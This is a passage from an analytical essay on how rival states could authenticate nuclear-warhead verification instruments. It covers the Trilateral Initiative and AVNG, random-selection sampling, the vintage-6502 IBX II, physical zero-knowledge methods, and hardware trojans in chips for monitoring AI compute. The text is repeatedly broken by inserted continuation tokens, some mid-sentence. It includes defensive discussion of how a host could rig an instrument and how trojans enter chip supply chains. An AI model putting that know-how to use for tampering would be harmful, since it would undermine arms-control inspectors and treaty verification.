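The test sources were also plutonium oxide, whereas a pit is metal. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) had warned about this kind of mismatch. Inspectors normally check an instrument with samples like the items they will measure, but they can't independently verify a classified sample without learning its secrets, so they have to use unclassified samples that may be quite different.

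The same paper partly addressed the fear that the system would behave differently in secure mode. Its design separated the security circuits from the measuring equipment, so that the equipment would have no information about which mode it was in. However, Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that the finished system relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems did. That probably made the separation harder for an inspector to check.

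### Why no system entered routine use

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. In September 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that the study had fulfilled its mandate. They said they would ask their experts to discuss further three-way cooperation, but Mayhew writes that no such meetings took place. Fuller says that work on monitoring warheads in general waned under Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin.

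No treaty required such an instrument either. Mayhew and colleagues explain that past US-Russian treaties mainly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly through counting rules.

But the technology was not ready in 2002 either. The participants had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. If the agency supplied it, the host might examine it privately and then reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. The participants agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so. They had developed a method only for plutonium, and had not agreed on costs or on what would count as irreversible removal from weapons programmes.

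Langner and colleagues report that the prototypes also had intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode, where diagnostic information was available. Finding the causes took a long time. The researchers suggested showing error codes only to the host, through a barrier that would assure the inspector that the host was not tampering with the system.

Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved authentication, costs and irreversibility with more time. That seems likely for costs, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, but less convincing for authentication. Fuller called authentication the major unresolved issue with information barriers, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still described it as an open problem in arms control. Even if both governments had stayed committed in 2002, they would have waited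 years for a working system. When AVNG was finished in 2009, the IAEA would still have needed to authenticate it before using it.

### Britain and Norway swap roles

Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together from the start. Their work on verifying warhead dismantlement began in 2007 and was the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Each country built a prototype of the joint design, which was a battery-powered unit with a gamma-ray detector and a red or green light.

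They tested both prototypes in Norway in June 2009, the same month as the Sarov demonstration. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an exercise in which Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and British inspectors represented Luvania, a fictional state without nuclear weapons. To avoid sharing weapons information, they used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of a warhead's nuclear material. Both prototypes recognized the cobalt-60, but the exercise did not test whether they could verify a real warhead.

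Nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise, although the equipment was designed to make authentication easier. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then take the original away to examine it. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

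## How can two opponents both trust the same instrument?

A cheating host would probably most want to alter the module that processes the data, and the inspectors in Norway could not examine that module after a measurement. Inspectors therefore need a reason to trust it before the measurement begins, or they have to judge it by examining other copies. American and Russian specialists have developed several procedures for this, and two treaties applied some of them to a real instrument.

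### A detector that both sides accepted

START I let inspectors use neutron detectors on cruise missiles and their containers. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* set out how the host country would accept these detectors. The inspecting side first handed over one of each item, and the host had 30 days to decide whether to allow that model. The inspecting side then brought complete sets to its inspectors' point of entry, where the host's experts could partly take each set apart while the inspecting side watched. The sets then stayed there in the inspecting side's own tamper-proof containers. Arriving inspectors checked the containers and chose a set to use.

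New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* kept most of these rules but shortened the examination of each delivery from five days to eight hours. It also let the host supply the detectors if both sides agreed. In that case the inspectors did the dismantling and then put their own seals on the host's containers. This joint custody protects a detector between visits only as well as the seals resist tampering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* assumes that a state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without being detected.

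Both treaties had the kind of acceptance test missing at Votkinsk. Two readings of the background radiation had to agree to within 30%, and the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15% of its laboratory value. The result of an inspection measurement was simple enough to check by hand. Under New START, the threshold was the average background count plus four times its square root. The square root is roughly how much such a count varies by chance. With a background of 400 counts, the threshold was 480, and an object that gave 480 or fewer was judged non-nuclear.

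When Sandia built new detectors for New START, the Russians inspected them for 30 days before approving them, according to *Russians inspect and approve radiation detectors* (2018).

The arrangement worked partly because these detectors collected few secrets, since inspectors used them mainly to confirm that nuclear material was absent. Inspectors tested little beyond whether the detectors responded to radiation, and they barely checked the counter's software. An instrument that measures a warhead is a harder case. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that the host will supply and handle the instrument, and keep every part that has recorded secrets.

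### Drawings, source code and anonymous purchases

If one side designs an instrument alone, the other has to search the finished machine for anything suspicious. Joint design lets both sides object to a part before anyone builds it. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) reports that an American working group considered design the most important stage for authentication. The paper recommends leaving out every function the measurement does not need, even if that means choosing an older processor over a faster one.

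The inspector can compare the machine with shared drawings and source code. Brotz describes a chain of comparisons: the circuit diagram against the agreed requirements, the board layout against the diagram, and the finished board against the layout. Software has a similar chain, from requirements to source code to compiled program. Once both sides trust a compiled program, they can easily check a later copy for changes by comparing hashes. The earlier comparisons are harder because someone has to judge whether two different descriptions specify the same functions and nothing more. In 2019 Brotz wrote that many of the tools for this were still a research topic or did not exist.

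Even perfect drawings don't guarantee that the instrument was built to match them. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously so that an adversary can't supply doctored ones, and doing the same for the compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program. Where practical, he would also buy enough processors for the whole inspection regime from a single production lot. This makes them easier to compare, but a flaw in the lot could then be in every instrument.

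### Twenty copies of one box

Suppose the host builds 20 copies of the box with the green light, all meant to be identical. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and five others to take home and tear down. The host doesn't know in advance which copy the inspector will use for the measurement, so it can't safely alter only that one.

If the host has altered one copy, the chance that it is among the five is 5/20, or 25%. If the host has altered ten, the chance that all five are clean is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 × 6/16, or about 1.6%, so teardown catches the host about 98% of the time. To benefit, the host also needs the inspector to pick an altered copy for the measurement:

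| Copies altered | Teardown finds one | Altered copy in use and teardown finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 81% | 6% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% |

If the inspector tears down five of the 20 copies, the host does best by altering three, which works about 8% of the time. If *r*, the chance that a cheating host has rigged the box, is 8%, a green light can multiply the odds that the host is honest by about twelve. Tearing down ten copies would lower *r* to 5%. With 20 copies, *r* can't go any lower, because the host can always alter one and hope the inspector picks it for the measurement.

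This assumes that teardown always reveals an alteration. If the inspector recognized an altered copy only half the time, the host's best chance would rise to about 14%. If the inspector could never recognize one, the host would alter all 20 and the sampling would be useless.

The copies also have to stay identical after the inspector chooses them. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) say in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the technique exchanges one problem for another, though people often treat it as a panacea. The inspector gains time and privacy to examine the equipment, but has to keep track of one copy in the host's building and others on their way home. Choosing modules instead of whole instruments makes this cheaper, but very small modules are easy to lose track of.

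If the inspector then reports a hidden switch, the host can reply that the inspector put it there. The inspector had sole custody of that copy, just as Iran had sole custody of the cameras from Karaj. Taking the copies apart with both sides present would avoid much of this dispute.

Inspectors may also fail to choose at random. Hauck and colleagues, drawing on psychology and research into stage magic, warn that people in a hurry choose predictably. An inspector might take the two components with the longest power cords because they are most convenient. People also miss substitutions when something distracts them, such as a fire alarm. Inspectors can address these problems inexpensively by using dice, picking both components before deciding which one to tear down, and putting them straight into sealed enclosures.

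### Who looks last?

Random selection could also help to settle the dispute over the last private inspection, which both sides want and only one can have. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way for both sides to gain confidence together:

1. The two sides develop the instrument jointly.
2. The host certifies several copies in private.
3. The inspector randomly chooses one copy for the measurement and at least one to take home, and any others go into storage under joint seal as spares.
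4. The inspector examines the take-home copies in its own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together.
6. They use it for the measurement.

The order of the second and third steps matters most. The inspector chooses copies after the host has certified them, so the sampling can catch any changes the host made during certification. At the end, each side inspects a different set of copies in private.

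The proposal is subject to the limits of sampling, and it could be expensive. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practical side of random selection is "not well understood" and that strict custody could become cumbersome. Kouzes and colleagues point out that the inspector also has to authenticate an instrument again after every repair or upgrade.

### Testing without a warhead

Both sides can watch the instrument measure unclassified samples whose contents they know. This test catches faulty designs, broken detectors and crude fakes such as a green LED wired to a battery. Letting the inspector choose the order of the samples makes it harder for the host to prepare a sequence of results in advance.

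The host usually owns the samples, the building and the plutonium, so MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could put a sample into the instrument without the host knowing which one it was. They suggest that a generator of artificial pulses might replace the samples, which would test everything except the detectors.

AVNG, the Russian system for checking plutonium, shows how far two governments got with these methods. Russia built it, but American experts followed the work for years. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) recalls that the two sides met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and emailed freely. By the 2009 demonstration, the American observers recognized every component, according to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), which had both American and Russian authors.

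Its builders used two computers. The control computer received the signals that showed whether a container's contents were secret. The measurement computer sent data to the control computer but could not receive any back, so nobody could use that link to tell the measurement computer which mode the system was in. Much of the electronics came from a standard series of modules, each with one clear job, which would have suited random selection.

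The plutonium samples needed authentication too. The Russian plant at Mayak made them, and a Russian institute measured them by three methods. American experts checked that the data matched the samples' certificates. The samples then travelled to Sarov under seal, and the participants checked the seals during the demonstration. The observers chose the next sample at one point, and later asked for a calibration run with an empty container instead of the one holding radioactive sources. The displays were consistent with both choices, which would have been hard to arrange with a prepared recording.

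These measures were much better than a panel of lights alone, but the Americans still relied on Russian measurements of the samples and never entered the room where AVNG was running. Thron and colleagues do not list teardown among the methods used. MacArthur and colleagues call the project only a partial demonstration of joint development.

### Changes that only a warhead would trigger

AVNG's one-way link did not solve the problem of the hidden switch. The measurement computer still measured the object's radiation, which differs between a weapon component and an oxide sample. An alteration that responded only to a weapon component would stay inactive through every test on unclassified samples, in any order. The inspector would have to examine the software and electronics to find it.

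*Differential fuzz testing* proposes a broader test. The inspector runs the untouched instrument through a secret, random series of settings, including abnormal ones, and records the results. After the host has finished certifying the instrument, the inspector repeats the series. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of results never match exactly, and the inspector checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. In a laboratory demonstration with radioactive caesium, the method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried.

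This tests the detector, electronics and software together, whereas a hash of the main program can miss changes elsewhere. But it would probably also miss a hidden switch that only a warhead triggers. The inspector also has to get the instrument back for the second run. The host is unlikely to allow that once the instrument has measured a secret object, so the second run would have to come before the measurement.

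### Splitting the instrument between the two sides

The two sides could each build part of the instrument, rather than argue over who should build all of it. Benz and Tolk proposed an architecture that identifies the modules each side cares about most. One side would supply such a module under an arrangement meant to let the other side trust it. Benz and Tolk believed this could work even with complex programmable parts and "may offer a major breakthrough".

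*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a way, developed at Sandia, to divide the supply of an instrument between host and inspector. The instrument has a "red" side, which processes the secret measurement, and a "black" side, which receives only the agreed result and communicates with the user. An American project had used this separation more than twenty years earlier. In the new design, the host supplies the red hardware and the inspector supplies its firmware, the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side.

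The host would build the part of the green-light box exposed to the warhead, so it would know that this part contained no foreign transmitter. The inspector would know what rule the program was supposed to apply, because the inspector had written it. Each would read the result on its own equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's indicator light.

The host would still need to read the inspector's program closely, in case it hid extra information in the answer or its timing. This seems manageable, since the program could be short and a hash could confirm that it was the version the host had approved. The inspector, however, would have to run the program on a processor the host supplied, and an altered processor could produce a green result whatever the program computed. Splitting the instrument therefore reduces what each side has to check, but the inspector still has to check the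 hardware, which is probably the most difficult part.

### Why there is still no general solution

No treaty has required inspectors to measure warheads through an information barrier, so no two governments have had to accept an instrument for this. START I did require a radiation detector, and its parties agreed on a detailed specification for it.

Without a treaty, designers don't know which objects they will have to measure or which facts they will have to hide. Luke thinks it is "clearly impossible" for the parties to design a general measurement system, because the problem is too large. He calls abstract research on advanced information barriers a waste of resources, since a barrier has to suit a particular measurement and the secrets it might expose. AVNG had to check only three fixed attributes, yet took more than seven years to go from contract to demonstration. Luke blames the delay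 partly on staff turnover and partly on budgets and policymakers.

The two sides also have to decide how much confidence is enough. Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost of authentication to rise steeply as the required confidence increases, and they expect confidence never to reach 100%. They leave the choice of level to policymakers. Some fifteen years later, American specialists were still developing a checklist for authenticating and certifying equipment. *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) calls the checklist an initial step towards a repeatable method. *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* (Benz, Tolk and MacDougall, 2017) draws on an international standard for the security of computer products. A standard could give both sides the same list of questions, but they would still need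 an evaluator whom both trusted, or two evaluators who agreed.

A treaty would probably have settled many of these questions, but inspectors would still have lacked a reliable way to find a hidden function in a programmable device.

Luke advised countries to work mostly on their own until negotiators had defined a treaty, and then to design the equipment jointly. That would avoid spending effort on instruments that no treaty needs. But if the next instrument took as long to develop as AVNG, the treaty could be in force for years before inspectors had an instrument to use.

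## Does simpler equipment solve the trust problem?

Inspectors have no reliable way to find a hidden function in a programmable device, so some researchers have built instruments with very little room to hide one. Two opponents can check a circuit of a few hundred parts one part at a time. A device with no spare memory can't store a warhead's spectrum, and a device with no radio can't transmit it. If the design is public, independent experts can also look for flaws. The same reasoning would favour passive parts, such as optical splitters, for monitoring data centres.

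Earlier information barriers relied heavily on processors. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues expect these to be the hardest parts of an instrument to verify (*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, 2016). *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an American system that used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine them, and a successor that ran Windows XP. Most of these projects aimed for simplicity, and Glaser blames gradual additions for their failure to achieve it. "Someone will add a bell and a whistle here or there", he says in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, until nobody completely understands the device.

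Buying a simple instrument has also become harder. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker et al., 2020) notes that most commercial radiation detectors now have smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer.

### An information barrier from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype, IBX II, around the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs and built a working replica out of separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that perhaps no other microprocessor is better understood at this level.

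They used the 6502 inside an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. The Apple IIe is well documented and has eight expansion slots, which made it easy to connect a detector. It is also common enough for each side to find its own.

The instrument compares an object's gamma rays with a template from a trusted reference object:

1. A gamma ray strikes a sodium-iodide crystal and makes a flash of light, which a light sensor turns into a voltage pulse. A higher pulse means a more energetic gamma ray.
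2. An add-on card holds the peak voltage while a converter turns it into a number. The computer reads only the first eight bits, so it sorts each gamma ray into one of 256 channels.
3. The computer stops after 262,144 gamma rays. Welding rods around the crystal contain thorium, which adds a peak at a known energy, and the program uses that peak to correct the scale.
4. The program merges the 256 channels into 12 broad bins.
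5. For each bin, it squares the difference between the measured count *M* and the template's count *T*, then divides by *T*. The sum over all 12 bins is the score, χ² = Σ(*M* − *T*)²/*T*. The object passes if its score is below an agreed threshold.

If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin, chance alone typically moves the measured count by about 100. A count of 10,100 adds 1 to the score, while a count of 10,500 adds 25. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 more for its data, so specialists from both sides could realistically read all of it.

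Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 sources to represent the genuine warhead. To represent a fake, they added a weak caesium-137 source further from the detector. They measured each arrangement 150 times, at two to three minutes per measurement, and the two sets of scores were clearly distinct.

They did not state an error rate, and they chose the threshold of 100 arbitrarily, since negotiators would set a real one. Even with no errors in 150 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%. The template also seems to have been the average of the same 150 genuine runs, which would make the match look very slightly better than it was. The experiment showed that a very old computer can do the necessary arithmetic, but detecting a little extra caesium is much easier than detecting a fake warhead designed by a state.

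In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) applied the same comparison to a 4.5 kg ball of plutonium. They set the threshold at 30, which they calculated would wrongly reject about one genuine object in a thousand, and all 100 measurements passed. They warn that real warheads of the same type differ in age and manufacture, which would make the scores vary more. This test included no fakes, so it provides little evidence of how often a fake would pass.

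Glaser and colleagues also proposed storing the template on a punched card that the host keeps. The instrument displays a hash of the card at each inspection, so the inspector can tell whether the host has changed the card. Random padding on the card stops the inspector from working out the 12 secret numbers by trying likely values until the hash matches. The inspector still has to trust the instrument to read the card and compute the hash correctly.

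Even a simple device can leak information. IBX II stops after counting a fixed number of gamma rays, so the length of a measurement reveals how strongly the object radiates. This is similar to the timing leak Tolk described. Glaser and colleagues suggest making IBX II wait until an agreed time before it displays the result.

*Vintage Verification* (Glaser and Kutt, 2018) describes a demonstration mode that displays the spectrum and the score. This mode is useful for testing, but it is another weakness because it could let the program detect when someone is testing it. AVNG's builders tried to prevent their measurement computer from detecting this.

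### Would anyone have tampered with a 6502?

Kütt and Glaser argue it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the 6502 to defeat an instrument that nobody had designed yet. The flaw would also have had to go unnoticed for more than forty years in one of the most closely studied chips ever made. This argument is strong if the chip really dates from that time.

But the 6502 is still in production, and the argument does not cover a chip made last year. Someone could also put a modern chip into an old package. An anonymous commenter on Hackaday's (2018) report of a talk by Kütt and Glaser similarly suggested that a modern processor and storage could fit into an old chip design and escape notice under X-rays. Kütt and Glaser planned to study whether high-resolution X-ray microscopy could compare a chip with the known 6502 circuit, or whether tests could establish a chip's age.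 Either would help, but the inspector would then be relying on a laboratory examination as well as on the chip's history. The 6502's large features should at least make hidden circuits much easier to find than they would be in a modern chip.

The add-on cards weaken the argument more. Their design is new, and every pulse from the detector passes through one of them, the data card, before it reaches the 6502. If someone altered that card, the old processor would correctly analyse false data. According to Hackaday, the researchers warned that even a tiny microcontroller used only for timing could store secrets or help fool the inspectors. They built the data card from simple amplifiers, basic logic chips and a converter. The other card contains a commercial high-voltage module, which they say would be easy to replace with separate parts.

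Glaser told Princeton Engineering that the 6502 was so simple that a backdoor would be basically impossible. That may be nearly true of an authentic 6502, but not of the whole instrument.

### Open designs and reprogrammable ones

The group's first barrier, IBX, was open in a different way, because it was meant to be a cheap, common platform that many people could examine for weaknesses. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, describes a $700 device built around the Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer with a fast signal converter. In 50 one-minute measurements of cobalt and 50 of cobalt with a little caesium, the device reliably distinguished the two.

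IBX ran Linux on a processor more than 800 times faster than the 6502 and had 512 megabytes of memory, which left a lot of room to hide something. Its software was public, but the hardware design of its Red Pitaya board was not fully public, so Kütt and colleagues called the board an interim solution. IBX II is much closer to their aim and costs about $250, according to Princeton Engineering.

Publishing code does not guarantee that readers will find its flaws. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and the 2015 task was to write the software for an imaginary information barrier.

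Sandia National Laboratories has moved towards more flexible equipment. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues propose a single barrier that could work with many kinds of sensor. It is built around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. They consider the FPGA less risky than a microprocessor because it has fewer unnecessary functions. The parties could also reuse the hardware and parts of its programming instead of authenticating and certifying a new instrument for every measurement.

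Sandia's main reason for accepting complexity is that nobody knows what the next treaty will require. Polack and colleagues point out that an instrument built for one measurement is useful only if negotiators agree to that measurement, and that negotiations don't leave enough time to develop another. AVNG took more than seven years, which supports their point. Polack's team proposes a chain of simple modules in which data can travel only forwards, so the final processor, which receives the most data, could not send commands back to the detector. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues accept even more complexity. They use machine learning to put an information barrier on commercial systems, partly to shorten development.

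Each new program for a reprogrammable barrier needs checking, and the FPGA itself is far harder to inspect than a 6502. The later Sandia design splits the supply between host and inspector, but this does not remove the problem. If negotiators have already settled on one measurement, a simple, fixed instrument is probably the better choice. Until then, Sandia's approach is more likely to produce something they can use.

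### A comparison with no electronics in the detector

Both kinds of barrier have a computer that handles secret data. Other designs use physics to hide the secrets before anyone records a measurement. One is based on an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested such a system with neutrons. Their detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. A photograph of the tube is enough to count the bubbles, so the detector needs no electronics.

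Suppose a neutron beam produces 1,000 bubbles in each tube when nothing is in the way. A genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300 bubbles at one position and 600 at another. The comparison then works as follows:

1. The host privately exposes the first tube until it has 700 bubbles and the second until it has 400. It prepares a set of tubes like this for every object, including a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts.
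2. The inspector chooses the angle of the measurement and decides at random which set of tubes goes behind which object.
3. The beam passes through each object into its tubes, while both sides check the beam's strength with their own equipment.
4. Both sides count the bubbles. A genuine warhead adds 300 to the first tube and 600 to the second, so both end up with about 1,000.
5. The inspector picks some tubes to clear and expose again, to check that they work properly.

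If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only the result that an empty beam would have given. The random variation in the counts also looks the same as with an empty beam, as long as the host prepared the tubes accurately.

The random choice in the second step stops the host from preparing special tubes for a fake. Suppose the host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one set of tubes for the reference and nine for the fakes. The inspector has a one in ten chance of putting the reference's tubes behind the reference, in which case everything matches. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second, independent round would reduce this to about 4%.

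The experiment used seven detectors and patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a cover. Philippe and colleagues combined ten exposures of each pattern, at about four minutes per exposure, for a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. They then calculated how likely a result at least this far from a flat pattern would be if the objects were identical:

| Object | Probability if identical |
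|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily detected the large changes, but the last fake would have passed if declaring a mismatch required strong evidence. For differences this small, Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests or a tighter criterion for accepting a match.

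They also tested only one angle and one neutron energy, with no nuclear material. Fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in similar ways, so a fake made of less valuable plutonium might pass. Measuring at several energies could help catch it. The method also protects the host's secrets only if the host's tubes match the warhead. If they don't, the bubbles will show a pattern that could reveal part of the design. That risk discourages cheating, but an honest mistake could expose the same information.

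### Hiding a warhead behind a secret foil

A group at MIT uses effects specific to each isotope. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, sets out the approach, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* reports a test of it.

Each isotope absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at specific energies, a process called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The MIT team sent a gamma-ray beam through an object and onto a foil containing the same isotopes. The object removed some of the gamma rays at those energies, and the rest made the foil emit gamma rays. Detectors measured the foil's emission, and lead shielded them from the object.

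In an inspection, the host would keep the foil's thickness secret. The inspector then couldn't tell whether a weak signal came from a thick object or a thin foil. But if the foil stays the same, a genuine warhead should give the same signal as the reference.

The team used plates of depleted uranium in place of a warhead and lead in the fakes. It set the alarm at a difference of three standard deviations from the reference. The genuine object differed by 1.7 standard deviations. Fakes in which lead replaced all the uranium differed by 7.9 to 10.7, and a fake in which it replaced half differed by 4.6. Testing each object took about an hour.

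This method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a full spectrum and might learn something about the warhead by comparing several peaks. The host could put extra plates of unknown thickness in the beam, so that this calculation would give only an upper limit.

Real warheads are also much thicker than the test objects. The team estimated that a dedicated facility, with a far stronger beam and ten times as many detectors, would cost about $5 million. Measurements there would take 15 to 20 minutes per direction for one uranium design and about five hours for the most difficult plutonium design.

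*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reduced the time to about five minutes per object by using slow neutrons, again with a secret filter. The test objects were made of molybdenum and tungsten. A box-shaped fake matched the cylindrical reference from the front, but not when both objects were turned by 45 and 90 degrees. However, a warhead's explosive could block all but about one in a thousand slow neutrons. The host would therefore have to remove the pit first, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody swapped it on the way to the measurement.

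### Is a secret foil still a black box?

Marleau (2025), in Sandia's *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, objects that both the Princeton and MIT methods still contain an information barrier, although a physical one. The inspector can't freely examine the host's prepared tubes or foils, which makes it harder to authenticate the measurement.

Marleau's alternative puts two objects on opposite sides of a detector, with a rotating mask between them. Each half of the mask is the reverse of the other, so when it blocks radiation from part of one object, it lets radiation through from the same part of the other. If the objects are identical, the total count stays constant as the mask turns. A simple counter with upper and lower alarms replaces the computer, and inspectors may examine all the equipment.

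In August 2025 the Sandia team took this system to Pantex and measured two warhead-like assemblies that contained no explosives. Marleau reports that the measurements demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. The team had only two assemblies, so it probably had to construct one of those cases from separate measurements of a single assembly, which its plan allowed. The method still includes a small barrier. The counter hides the actual count from the inspectors, because small fluctuations could reveal design details if someone saved the data from many measurements.

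Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, kept the secret foil but removed all programmable electronics from the measurement. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, most large enough to handle. Neutrons of different energies reach the detector at different times. The circuit counts them only during an agreed interval and diverts all other signals to ground, so the full raw signal exists in only 15 components.

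In their test, highly enriched uranium was the reference and depleted uranium the fake. They compared the count at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs with the count at an energy that neither material absorbs strongly. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. They used data from two days when the neutron source was stable, because its output had varied by more than 15% on another day.

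Kowitt and colleagues say that 1980s computers ease the authentication problem without eliminating it, because they still run software. Their own circuit does not eliminate it either, because someone could substitute a component during manufacture or shipping, and the inspector also has to trust the detector, power supply, cables and neutron source.

They suggest that the inspector could supply several copies of the equipment and let the host take apart all but two. For *n* copies, they put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 0.5% for 20 copies. But this is the chance that two altered copies both escape disassembly. A single altered copy would escape with probability 2/*n*, or 10% for 20 copies, which matters because a spy might need only one leaking instrument.

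### The price of simplicity

Old or simple electronics do not always slow a measurement. At the expected rate of 2,000 gamma rays a second, IBX II would need more than two minutes to collect enough data even with a modern processor. The analog circuit does take longer, because it can measure only one interval at a time. Kowitt and colleagues had to repeat the measurement across an absorption line to trace its shape, whereas a digital recorder captures the whole spectrum at once. Parallel circuits would save time but add parts to check.

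A bigger limitation is that these devices have very narrow uses. Most can only check whether an object matches a reference, which has to be genuine. They can't measure how much plutonium an unfamiliar object contains. To measure something else, inspectors would need different hardware or settings, and probably another round of negotiation.

That would be acceptable for a treaty under which inspectors checked hundreds of warheads of a few known types. The parties could spend years examining one small circuit and then use copies of it in every inspection. They would still need random selection and joint custody to make sure the copy beside the warhead was the one they had agreed on.

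## Can a chip be shown to contain no hidden circuits?

Two opponents could check a 6502 processor almost transistor by transistor, but equipment for monitoring AI computing may need modern chips with billions of transistors. Nobody can yet show that such a chip is free of hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to its circuits, but inspectors can rule out some kinds of change and make others harder to hide.

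*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the verifier has to check both that the manufactured chip matches its claimed design and that the design has no backdoor. A microscope can help show that a chip matches its design, but a chip that matches perfectly will still contain any backdoor the designer put in.

HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* notes that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware trojan in practical use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful trojan would stay hidden, and a state trying to cheat on a treaty would have more reason than most to build one.

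### From design to delivery

Most chip companies buy parts of their designs from other companies and pay a manufacturer to make the chips. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) examines the stages of a chip's life and concludes that someone can insert a trojan into its circuits only during design, integration or manufacturing. The later stages have other weaknesses.

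The bought-in parts are licensed blocks, ready-made circuits for common jobs such as controlling memory. A vendor could add a function to a block, and the buyer would have no clean version to compare it with. The added function would appear in the block's design files as logic that its specification doesn't explain, but vendors often want to keep those files secret. *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a way for buyers to verify a block while its design stays confidential.

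Design software then turns the engineers' description of the chip into a layout, which maps every transistor and wire. Someone who tampered with this software could add circuits that no engineer wrote. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) analyses such attacks. The layout would no longer match the description, so a comparison using another company's software might reveal the change.

The design company sends the layout file to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The foundry turns the file into a set of masks, which work like stencils for printing the pattern onto silicon. An outsider who intercepted the file, or a single employee with access to it, could alter it. The file's hash would change, and every chip made from the altered file would have the alteration. During fabrication, engineers who control the chemistry could also make changes that appear in no file, so the only evidence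 would be in the silicon.

After fabrication, a dishonest tester could let altered chips through, which is why Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage. A packaging company could put a second chip inside the case, although an X-ray would probably show it. Someone also has to load secret keys into the chip, and could copy them without leaving a physical trace. A person with a key may not need a trojan. The designer can usually sign updates to the chip's built-in software, and could abuse that power years after delivery.

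A distributor could swap genuine chips for lookalikes during shipping. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the chip industry trade association SEMI, describes using digital signatures and hashes to connect the design files, the manufacturing records and the finished chip. This should expose most swaps. The article says it also prevents trojans, but that claim is too strong. A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, so a trojan that was already in the layout would get a valid signature.

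Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer the most dangerous of these people. They rate the threat at 10 if everyone colludes, 8 if the manufacturer stays honest and 6 if the designer does. These ratings are relative judgements, not measurements. They reason that a designer knows which inputs almost never occur and can use one as a trigger, while a manufacturer has to add circuits that someone might notice. But a manufacturer can make some changes without adding circuits.

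### Changes that the layout does not show

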